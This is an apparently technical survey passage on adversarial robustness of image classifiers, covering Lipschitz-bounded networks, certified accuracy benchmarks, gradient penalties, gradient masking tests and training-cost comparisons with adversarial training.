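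Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the same problem in a small network trained without any constraint. The product of the layers' norms was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere, while that slope was 1.13 times the typical steepest slope near an image. Nearly all the looseness therefore came from multiplying the norms rather than from using one constant for all inputs. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a provably tighter bound, but computing it for every pair of classes becomes slow in very deep networks or with many classes.

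### How the main methods enforce a bound

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, keep the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal, so that all its singular values are close to 1. After each ordinary training update, they apply a second one:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The Parseval update changes each singular value σ of a weight matrix to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944, and another update makes it 0.995. Residual layers normally add their inputs together, which would also add the inputs' Lipschitz constants, so Parseval networks take a weighted average instead.

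The method adds no computation at test time, but it gives no strict bound, because one correction per training step leaves the matrices only approximately orthonormal. Small errors compound with depth, so if the norm of every layer drifts up to 1.05, the bound for 50 layers is 11.5.

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, puts the product L into the loss without constraining individual layers. Before computing cross-entropy, it adds √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one, where c is the radius to certify. The correct logit must then exceed the others by the margin needed to certify that radius. Training estimates each spectral norm with one step of power iteration, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. Power iteration repeatedly applies the layer to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction the layer stretches most.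 After training, certification requires one accurate calculation of L and then only the logits for each input.

Orthogonal layers make the bound exact at every training step. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a stack of such layers neither stretches a perturbation nor shrinks the useful signal. Most methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. With two inputs, θ − θᵀ has a single free number, which is the angle of the rotation its exponential produces.

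Training has to repeat this calculation on every forward pass and differentiate through it. At test time, the network can usually use stored weights and run as fast as an ordinary one. Brau and colleagues note some exceptions. The SOC method approximates the exponential separately for each input, and other methods need a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer.

GloRo networks, introduced by Leino and colleagues, add an extra output that means "not certified". In the tighter version of the method, its logit is

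max over i ≠ j of (z_i + εK_ij),

where j is the predicted class and K_ij bounds how fast the difference between logits i and j can change. Suppose the top two logits are 4 and 1.5 and K_ij is 10. At an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, the extra logit is 2.91, so the predicted class wins and the image is certified. At a budget of 0.3, the extra logit is 4.5 and the network abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy and treats the extra output as always wrong, which rewards the network for having large margins and small layer norms. Lipschitz-margin training raises all the wrong logits, including those of classes that pose no threat, whereas GloRo responds mainly to the closest competitor.

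On CIFAR-10, a GloRo network had 77.0% clean accuracy and 58.4% certified accuracy at 36/255. An epoch took 6.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 for ordinary training. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took more than ten hours.

These certificates are sound only if the program computes L correctly. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's reference implementation that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

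### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), reported what were then the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz-bounded networks on nearly every benchmark they tested. Their optimizer multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation, so the weights stay orthogonal without a separate conversion from θ. They also proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions and combines neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its channels.

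The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the best earlier network, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025. The certified accuracies are for CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 budgets, and some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million weights | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
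| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, an older network with nearly orthogonal layers still has the best result at 108/255 (49.0%), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

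On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network had certified 14.2%. Hu and colleagues report a 3-point lead for LipNeXt at 36/255, but their comparison leaves out networks trained on generated images. BRONet, trained with generated images, certified 40.7% at 36/255 with 86 million weights, so most of LipNeXt's added size brought little benefit at that radius.

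All these ℓ2 radii are far too small to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Whether the constraint limits what a network can learn

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that bounding a network by its layer norms restricts the functions it can represent. Their example is the absolute value function, which a ReLU network can write as

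|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the smallest possible product of layer norms for a ReLU network that computes it is provably 2 under the ℓ∞ norm. Along any straight line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two ends, add up to at most twice the product of the layer norms. For |x| this total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product must be at least 2. A zigzag with nine corners and slopes of ±1 has a total of 20, so the product must be at least 10, although the function's Lipschitz constant is still 1.

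In their MNIST experiments, penalizing the product for a two-layer network at first enlarged the certified region, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy and eventually stopped helping. The same happened on the training images, so they concluded that the network was underfitting.

They also proved that good Lipschitz classifiers exist, so their objection is to the way networks compute the bound. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A function with a small enough Lipschitz constant could therefore certify those images to a radius of 2.29, more than five times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table above. However, they expected the function in their proof to generalize poorly.

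Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, quote the claim by Huster and colleagues as a misconception. Dividing any ordinary network g by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same predictions. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore have any decision boundary that an ordinary network can. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

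But rescaling does not improve the certificates, because it also divides the margins by L. The two papers are therefore compatible. A constrained network can represent any boundary, but it cannot certify the full distance to that boundary if its layer norms give too high a bound on its slope.

The GroupSort activation function, which Béthune and colleagues use, removes this problem for |x|. It sorts its inputs in small groups instead of setting negative values to zero. Suppose the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting them gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1, so the product of their norms equals the true Lipschitz constant.

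According to Brau and colleagues, GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a tight bound, but the proof is for ℓ∞ and does not transfer directly to ℓ2. A 2025 result shows that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can do the same even with ReLU. These proofs cover single-output functions, and the multi-output case is still open.

Béthune and colleagues blame the low accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on the loss. Suppose two images from opposite classes are a distance of 1 apart. A 1-Lipschitz score can give them at best +0.5 and −0.5, so the cross-entropy loss on each is at least 0.474. The loss then strongly rewards widening margins that are already safe, even at the expense of misclassifying a few difficult images. Multiplying the score by 20 inside the loss lowers the minimum to 0.00005, so the misclassified images can dominate training.

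This multiplier therefore controls the balance between accuracy and certified radius. A small convolutional network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a suitable multiplier. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports the same kind of control for networks that label every pixel of an image.

### Local slopes in trained networks

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether robust classification requires a loss of accuracy. They measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images of different classes was 0.212 for two training images and 0.220 for a test image and a training image. Perturbing both images by 8/255 would reduce the distance between them by at most 0.063. MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet were also well separated,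 apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier based on the distance to each class is perfectly accurate and withstands perturbations up to r. It needs a Lipschitz constant of only 1/r near the data. The proof assumes that the location of every possible image of each class is known, so it shows that such a classifier exists but not how to learn one from examples.

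To see how close real training methods come, they searched around each test image for the largest change in the network's outputs relative to the size of the perturbation, and averaged the results. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks attacked with PGD-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031, about 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked images.

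| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean, test | PGD-10, training images | PGD-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.74% | 25.26% | 21.32% |
| Local linearity penalty (LLR) | 94.7 | 91.44% | 26.55% | 22.05% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 13.1 | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

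Yang and colleagues conclude that more robust networks mostly have smaller local Lipschitz constants. The network trained with a gradient penalty is an exception. Its constant is nearly the same as the adversarially trained network's, but its robust accuracy is half as high. Smaller margins could explain this, because robustness depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant.

The training-image column shows that adversarial training made the network robust on almost all its training images, though much of this robustness did not carry over to test images. The two penalties did not make it robust even on the training images. Better settings would probably narrow the gap, because Yang and colleagues were not trying to get the best result from each method, and their LLR network is far less robust than the original one.

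### What the global guarantee costs

In principle, a single global Lipschitz constant can certify as many images as local constants can. Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier can be certified on a finite set of images using local constants, another classifier can be certified on the same images using one global constant. Their proof constructs a function whose value is the distance to the decision boundary, so its slope is the same everywhere.

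A trained network's slope varies between inputs. For the CIFAR-10 GloRo network, the global bound was 15.8, the steepest slope found anywhere was 11.0, and the steepest slope found near a test image averaged 3.7. The certificate divides every margin by the global bound, so a typical image gets a much smaller radius than the slope near it might justify. Replacing 15.8 with 11.0 would raise certified accuracy from about 58% to 64%.

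The slope limit applies to test images too, but large margins on training images may not carry over to them. When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the training data raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%.

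The constraint also limits the choice of architecture. Attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so their slope is unbounded if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A local penalty avoids these restrictions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a gradient penalty to train a Swin-B, which uses attention, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet is about 21 points higher than that of the best LipNeXt network. But the penalty does not guarantee a small slope near test images, and only an attack or a separate local bound can reveal a steep one there.

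## When small gradients do not mean robustness

A network trained with a gradient penalty can reduce the slope of the loss at the training images without moving its decision boundary. For example, it can become more confident, or keep the loss flat at each image and steep a short distance away. Attacks that follow the gradient may then fail even though adversarial examples are as close as before. This is called gradient masking, and so many defences were found to rely on it around 2018 that researchers still distrust small gradients. Some penalized networks have failed tests for gradient masking, but the best ones have passed, so their remaining shortfall in robustness must have other causes.

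### Confidence shrinks the gradient

The earlier logistic model, whose weights have an ℓ1 norm of 30.72, gives the wrong class a probability of 0.119 at an image with a margin of 2. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the margin to 20 and cuts that probability to about 0.000000002. This makes the margin ten times as steep but the loss gradient 5.8 million times smaller.

The margin and its slope have both grown tenfold, so the attacker still needs a change of 2/30.72, or 16.6/255, to reach the decision boundary.

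| Logits multiplied by | Clean loss | ℓ1 norm of loss gradient | Smallest fooling perturbation | Adversarial loss at 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 1.38 | 16.6/255 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 3.66 | 16.6/255 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000006 | 16.6/255 | 4.11 |

At 20/255, just past the boundary, the larger logits more than quadruple the adversarial loss, while the penalty that should approximate its rise above the clean loss almost disappears. Larger logits also lower the clean loss, so both parts of the training objective favour them. Smaller logits reduce the gradient too, but they raise the clean loss.

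Training can produce small gradients this way, as it did with the overconfident first version of SOAR. Defensive distillation had the same weakness. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) explains that attackers got around that defense by using the logits instead of the probabilities.

An attack can succeed even when the gradient is tiny. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it still finds the worst perturbation when the logits are multiplied by 10. When they are multiplied by 100, the probability of the wrong class is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. Attacking the logit margin avoids this problem.

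Confidence can also be a sign of real robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues write the loss gradient as

∇ℓ = sum over wrong classes k of p_k(∇z_k − ∇z_c),

where c is the correct class. They infer that reducing ordinary classification error is itself a reasonable defence, because a larger margin takes a steeper slope to overcome. The formula also concentrates the penalty on images near a decision boundary, where it matters most. That reasoning is sound if the margin grows faster than its slope. Rescaling makes both grow equally, and the gradient of the loss cannot tell the difference.

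### Flat at the image, steep nearby

Let t be the average distance, in pixel levels, that an attacker has moved the pixels in the most harmful direction. Suppose the loss is 0.1 up to t = 2 and then rises by 1 per level:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Slope | 0 | 0 | kink | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The slope and curvature are both zero at the image, so an exact gradient or Hessian penalty is also zero. But at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the probability of the correct class can fall from 0.90 to 0.002. ReLU networks can form kinks where a flat region turns steep, which is one reason smooth activations help a gradient penalty.

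Rounding the pixel values before classification is an extreme case. It turns the classifier into a staircase function, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses a staircase function to make CLEVER, a method that estimates the distance to an adversarial example from sampled gradients, overestimate that distance.

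Random restarts help less than the one-dimensional picture suggests. The effects of a random perturbation of up to 8 levels per pixel mostly cancel across 3,072 inputs, so t typically changes by only 0.08. PGD could restart thousands of times without reaching the slope. An adversarial example from another network might reach it immediately if the two networks share the harmful direction.

Smoothing the kink makes the attack much easier. If a softplus with a sharpness of 5 replaces the kink, the slope at the image is about 0.00005 instead of zero. This slope adds almost nothing to the penalty but has the correct sign, so a single FGSM step of 8 levels raises the loss to 6.1. Sign attacks fail when gradients are exactly zero, very noisy or pointing the wrong way, as they do after catastrophic overfitting.

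### Larger budgets, new images and lost accuracy

A network can be free of gradient masking and still be less robust than an adversarially trained one. One reason is that the second-order term of the loss grows with the square of the perturbation budget. The ImageNet results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues roughly fit this pattern. Each doubling of the budget up to 4/255 multiplied the accuracy gap between the gradient penalty and PGD-3 training by about three or four, though accuracy is only an indirect measure of loss.

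Training also does less to keep gradients small on new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked gradient norms on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, for networks trained without PGD and with PGD at various strengths. After about 50 epochs, the average norm fell steadily on the training images but rose on the test images. The norms also stopped depending on image size for the training images, but still depended on it for the test images.

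With little or no PGD training, the test loss began to rise after about 40 epochs, even though test accuracy kept improving. The networks became more vulnerable as the loss rose. Stopping training at the lowest test loss gave slightly lower accuracy but made the networks much harder to attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, a network's gradients drift back towards the large values they had at initialization. Growing confidence may partly explain this. Suppose the logistic model has a margin of 2 on every training image and on 90% of test images, but a margin of −2 on the other 10%, which it misclassifies. The average gradient norm is 3.66 on training images and 6.0 on test images. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the training average almost to zero and raises the test average to 30.7, without changing any prediction.

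Measurements by Srinivas and colleagues showed that gradient penalties do not close this gap. But poor generalization cannot fully explain the vulnerability, because the gradient penalty that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested left most of the training images vulnerable as well.

A stronger penalty can improve robustness, but it also lowers clean accuracy, which robust accuracy can never exceed. When Finlay and Oberman raised the weight of their ℓ2 penalty from 0.1 to 1, the average distance to an adversarial example grew from 0.63 to 0.81, but clean error rose from 8.03% to 20.31%.

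### Tests for masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood attack, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

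One of these attacks runs the network normally in the forward pass but replaces a hard-to-differentiate layer with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues note that this can also yield more useful gradients from a network that is already differentiable. An attacker could therefore use the slope of softplus instead of ReLU's in the backward pass. This would be a natural test for a ReLU network trained with a gradient penalty.

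*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) measures this problem as a network's obscurity to an attack, defined as the true adversarial loss minus the loss that the attack finds. Nobody can compute the true loss, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the network's obscurity to a weaker one. An ImageNet defence that removes noise from images had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation and 0% under the paper's attacks, so all of its apparent robustness was due to obscurity.

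Their gradient-free attack, SPSA, adds a random pattern of small changes to the input, subtracts the same pattern from the input, and compares the two results. Averaging many comparisons estimates the slope. Because the two changed inputs are a finite distance apart, the estimate can reflect a jump or kink that the exact gradient does not. They also attacked the margin between logits instead of the cross-entropy, because logits behave more linearly than probabilities.

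Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A single-step attack fools more images than an iterative one, which has probably got stuck.
- An attack that cannot see the network's gradients beats one that can.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Accuracy barely falls as the budget grows.
- Some images survive an unlimited budget, although an attacker who can replace the whole image should always succeed.

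*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this experience into a longer checklist. It recommends doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy falls further, and counting the model as fooled on an image if any attack succeeds. Above all, it recommends working out why a defence might stop existing attacks and designing a new attack based on that reason. For a gradient penalty, this means at least attacking the logits and transferring adversarial examples from other networks.

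They also warn that the checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had nonetheless begun to treat its five signs as a conclusive test. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring the degree of masking instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. That suits penalties well because a network can be partly robust and partly masked.

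*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses two further checks for the failures described above. It plots the loss under FGSM against the perturbation budget, where a steady linear rise suggests that the first-order approximation still holds. It also uses an attack that rescales the logits so that overconfidence does not mask the gradient.

AutoAttack now does much of this by combining gradient attacks on two losses with a gradient-free search. Croce and Hein point out that two attacks can leave a model with similar accuracy but succeed on different images, so combining them is stronger than using either alone. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard lists each defence's AutoAttack result beside the best known estimate. An attack designed for one defence can therefore still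 correct that defence's AutoAttack result.

### Which penalties pass

| Penalty | Main check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, smooth Swin-B | AutoAttack, extra steps, transferred examples, larger budgets | No sign of masking |
| Local linearity (LLR), CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | Accuracy as reported |
| Finite-difference gradient penalty | PGD and three other attacks | No clear sign of masking, but no AutoAttack result |
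| CURE | SPSA | Little sign of masking, but no AutoAttack result |
| Jacobian penalty | PGD-40 | Low accuracy at 8/255 even under this attack |
| SOAR | Targeted APGD-DLR | Accuracy fell from 56% to 18% |

The Swin-B and LLR results are the best evidence that the flatness is real. If uninformative gradients had protected these networks, the gradient-free attack or the attacks on the logits should have done far more damage than ordinary PGD. The Swin-B network's remaining weakness is that its flat region does not extend far enough from the clean images.

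Finlay and Oberman's evidence is good for its time because they did not rely on gradient attacks alone. PGD was the strongest attack on most images, but another attack was stronger on a significant share, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated robustness. This does not prove gradient masking, because some of the other attacks minimize the size of the perturbation, whereas PGD only keeps it within a budget.

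Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties closely matched PGD training, but that result is weaker evidence on this point. Their attacks included single-step methods, PGD and DeepFool, all of which follow gradients, and their perturbation budget was very small. The experiment supports the first-order theory, but it could not have revealed gradient masking.

### Features that a penalty may leave in place

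Even without gradient masking, a network can rely on the wrong parts of an image. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* that gradient penalties leave "class-specific non-robust features" untouched. They treat e^(z_i) as proportional to the joint probability density of an image and label i. Under this interpretation, penalizing ∇z_i for the correct class smooths the density of images with that label, but not the effect of the same features on other classes.

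The argument is about the gradient of a single logit, but most penalties use the gradient of the loss, which includes every class, weighted by its probability. The objection still applies to classes to which the network assigns very low probability at a training image, because their logits can be steep while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

The experiment to test this idea used BlockMNIST, which attaches a meaningless block above or below each handwritten digit. Leakage, which measures how much the block contributes to the prediction, should be zero. The proposed penalty acts on the gradient of log(sum over k of e^(z_k)), which smooths the density of images regardless of label.

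| Training | Leakage | Clean | ℓ2 PGD-20 | ℓ∞ PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Hessian penalty | 4.258 | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Density penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| PGD adversarial training | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

The gradient penalty reduced leakage by 5%, compared with 37% for PGD training, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points on an easy task. The Hessian penalty increased leakage and gave no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. PGD-20 is a weak test, so the robust accuracies may be too high.

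The proposed explanation is less convincing than the measurements. The gradient of log(sum over k of e^(z_k)) is the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients. When the network is confident, this is almost the same as the gradient of the predicted class's logit, the quantity the paper criticizes. The density penalty has a loophole too. A network could make it exactly zero, without changing any prediction, by subtracting log(sum over k of e^(z_k)) from every logit.

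Results on photographs are also mixed. On celebrity portraits where hair colour correlates with gender, the gradient penalty raised the lowest accuracy of any group from 49.9% to 82.7%. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, it lowered this measure from 62.9% to 58.2%. A gradient penalty can evidently suppress some spurious features, but not reliably.

### Gradient measurements in networks trained by reinforcement learning

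Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report small gradients without robustness in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. Their training method uses no sensitivity penalty. The network picks a class at random, partly according to its own predictions, and learns only when the pick is correct. The table compares a six-layer network trained this way with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10.

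| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.88% | 74.98% |
| PGD, ℓ2, 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| APGD-CE | 15.42% | 16.71% |

An ℓ2 budget of 7 is about four times the length of an 8/255 change to every pixel, so 55.77% accuracy would be extraordinary if it were real. But the result shows two classic signs of masking. Accuracy falls only 19 points as the budget grows from 0.25 to 7, and adversarial examples transferred from the ordinary network reduce it to 8.29%. Zou and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples still exist but are hard to find with PGD.

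The attack may partly explain this result, since the same attack left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 46% accuracy and a pretrained one with 68%. Zou and colleagues attribute these accuracies to the smoother features of deeper networks. A failing attack is the likelier explanation, because Finlay and Oberman found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of only 0.12 from an undefended CIFAR-10 network's test images.

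Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 36.27% accuracy under APGD-CE, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. The advantage remained under transferred examples and the gradient-free Square Attack, so it may be genuine. However, the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100, so it is hard to tell what caused the gain.

The gradient norm at clean images barely reflected these results. It averaged 1.95 with reinforcement learning and 2.16 with ordinary training, a difference of 10%, while accuracy under the large ℓ2 attack differed by 51 points. The direction of the gradient distinguished the networks more clearly. Successive PGD gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the network trained with reinforcement learning, where consecutive steps therefore partly undid each other.

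## Robust accuracy and training cost compared with adversarial training

Sensitivity penalties usually need less computation than multi-step adversarial training, but no less than single-step adversarial training. Networks trained with these penalties have lower robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks on public leaderboards. Much of that gap comes from extra data and larger models, and some of the rest depends on which adversarially trained network is the baseline.

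### Counting passes through the network

Counting the forward and backward passes per batch gives a rough comparison of training compute. Ordinary training needs one forward pass for the loss and one backward pass for the weight gradient. Each PGD step adds two more, so PGD-K takes 2K + 2 passes and FGSM training takes 4.

A gradient penalty with double backpropagation runs forward to the loss and backward to the pixels, then differentiates through both of those passes, which makes four. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five, and their timings support the higher number, since the penalty took 2.47 times as long per batch as ordinary training. The same reasoning gives counts for the other penalties:

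- Finite differences take 5 passes. Two at the clean image find the direction, one computes the loss at the shifted image, and two more carry the weight gradients back from the two losses.
- A Jacobian penalty with one random projection takes 4 or 5, because it is double backpropagation from a random mix of logits instead of the loss. The exact penalty for C classes would take 2C + 2, or 2,002 on ImageNet.
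- CURE takes 8 to 10, because it computes input gradients at two points and differentiates through both.
- LLR with K search steps takes about 2K + 6. The clean loss and its gradient need 2 passes, the search 2K, the loss at the final point 1, and the weight update 3.

| Training method | Passes per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 |
| FGSM | 4 |
| Jacobian penalty, one projection | 4 to 5 |
| Gradient penalty, either method | about 5 |
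| PGD-2 | 6 |
| PGD-3 | 8 |
| CURE | 8 to 10 |
| LLR, 2 search steps | about 10 |
| PGD-7 | 16 |
| LLR, 10 search steps | about 26 |

Training with a gradient penalty takes less compute than PGD training with two or more steps, but slightly more than FGSM training. It saves only one pass in six compared with PGD-2. A penalty is preferable to FGSM only if it improves stability or accuracy.

Measured times only roughly match these counts. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 runs, finite differences took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, as expected from the count, but double backpropagation took 4.8 times as long. Srinivas and colleagues measured equal times for CURE and PGD-3.

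The count can also exaggerate how long PGD training takes. On a small MNIST network, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports that an epoch of PGD-K training took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds. Each attack step added about half the time of ordinary training, partly because an attack step needs no weight gradients. PGD-40 therefore took about 20 times as long as ordinary training, compared with the 41 times expected based on the count.

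### Memory, tuning and epochs

PGD can discard its stored activations after each attack step, so its peak memory is close to that of ordinary training. Double backpropagation must store the intermediate gradients from the backward pass as well as the activations, and CURE stores two sets of both. If ordinary training already fills the GPU's memory, either method requires a smaller batch.

Finite differences can avoid this. Their weight update is a weighted sum of two ordinary gradients, so a program can compute the two losses first and then backpropagate from one image at a time. This takes one extra forward pass, which brings the total to six passes and removes the saving over PGD-2.

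Penalties also add settings to tune. Qin and colleagues chose the two LLR weights by a sweep. Relative to the clean loss, the weight on γ was 2 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for ImageNet. The weight on the slope term was 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and either 2 or 3 for ImageNet, depending on the budget. Settings evidently do not carry over from one dataset to another. Four full-length trial runs of a gradient penalty require more passes than one run of PGD-7.

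The number of epochs can matter more than the computation per batch. CURE's 20 epochs of fine-tuning amount to 160 to 200 passes per image, compared with 1,760 for 110 epochs of PGD-7. But CURE starts from an already trained network, and 30 epochs of FGSM from scratch take only 120 passes per image. Adversarial training can also start from a trained network, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did for both PGD-3 and the gradient penalty, so the penalty's advantage there comes entirely from using less computation per batch.

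### Four methods under the same attack

Most papers test only their own method thoroughly, but Qin and colleagues trained networks with four methods on CIFAR-10, using the same WideResNet-28-8, softplus activation and learning-rate schedule. They attacked all of the networks at 8/255 on the full test set. The table compares a weak attack of 20 sign steps with their Multi-Targeted attack, which targets every wrong class in turn. The last two rows show networks that other groups had published.

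| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |
| Adversarial training, published | 87.25% | 48.89% | 44.54% |
| CURE, published | 80.76% | 39.76% | 37.57% |

Adversarial training is 2.5 points more accurate than LLR under the weak attack but 2.3 points less accurate under the strong one, where it also falls behind TRADES. Its accuracy drops by 8 points between the two attacks, while the other three methods lose between 2 and 3. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may mask gradients to some extent. CURE is the least accurate under both attacks, but it trails adversarial training by 3.4 points under the strong attack, compared with 8.2 under the weak one.

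The training recipe had a larger effect than the choice among the top three methods. Qin and colleagues' version of CURE was 7.9 points more robust than the published network, and their adversarially trained network was 4.3 points more robust than its published counterpart. They attribute these gains mainly to the learning-rate schedule.

A published TRADES network, a WideResNet-34-10, had 52.58% accuracy under the same attack, better than both of the LLR paper's own softplus versions of TRADES. LLR's best result, 52.81% on a WideResNet-40-8, was only 0.2 points higher than the published network's. LLR did not save computation here either, since its 10 or 15 search steps take about 26 or 36 passes per batch.

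RobustBench and Qin et al. may have tested CURE networks with different weights. The robust accuracies they report are close, at 38.50% and 37.57% respectively, but the clean accuracies are 83.11% and 80.76%. RobustBench lists its network as a ResNet-18, yet the CURE paper reports 83.1% for its WideResNet. Several networks on the leaderboard, including TRADES, also used a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. That difference is small, but TRADES leads LLR by only 0.24 points on the leaderboard.

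### The leaderboards in late 2026

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) achieved it with a WideResNet-94-16, adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is an AutoAttack result for the same network with MeanSparse, an added operator that suppresses small variations in the network's features. With MeanSparse, the network's robust accuracy falls to 73.10% under a version of APGD that approximates the operator's gradient.

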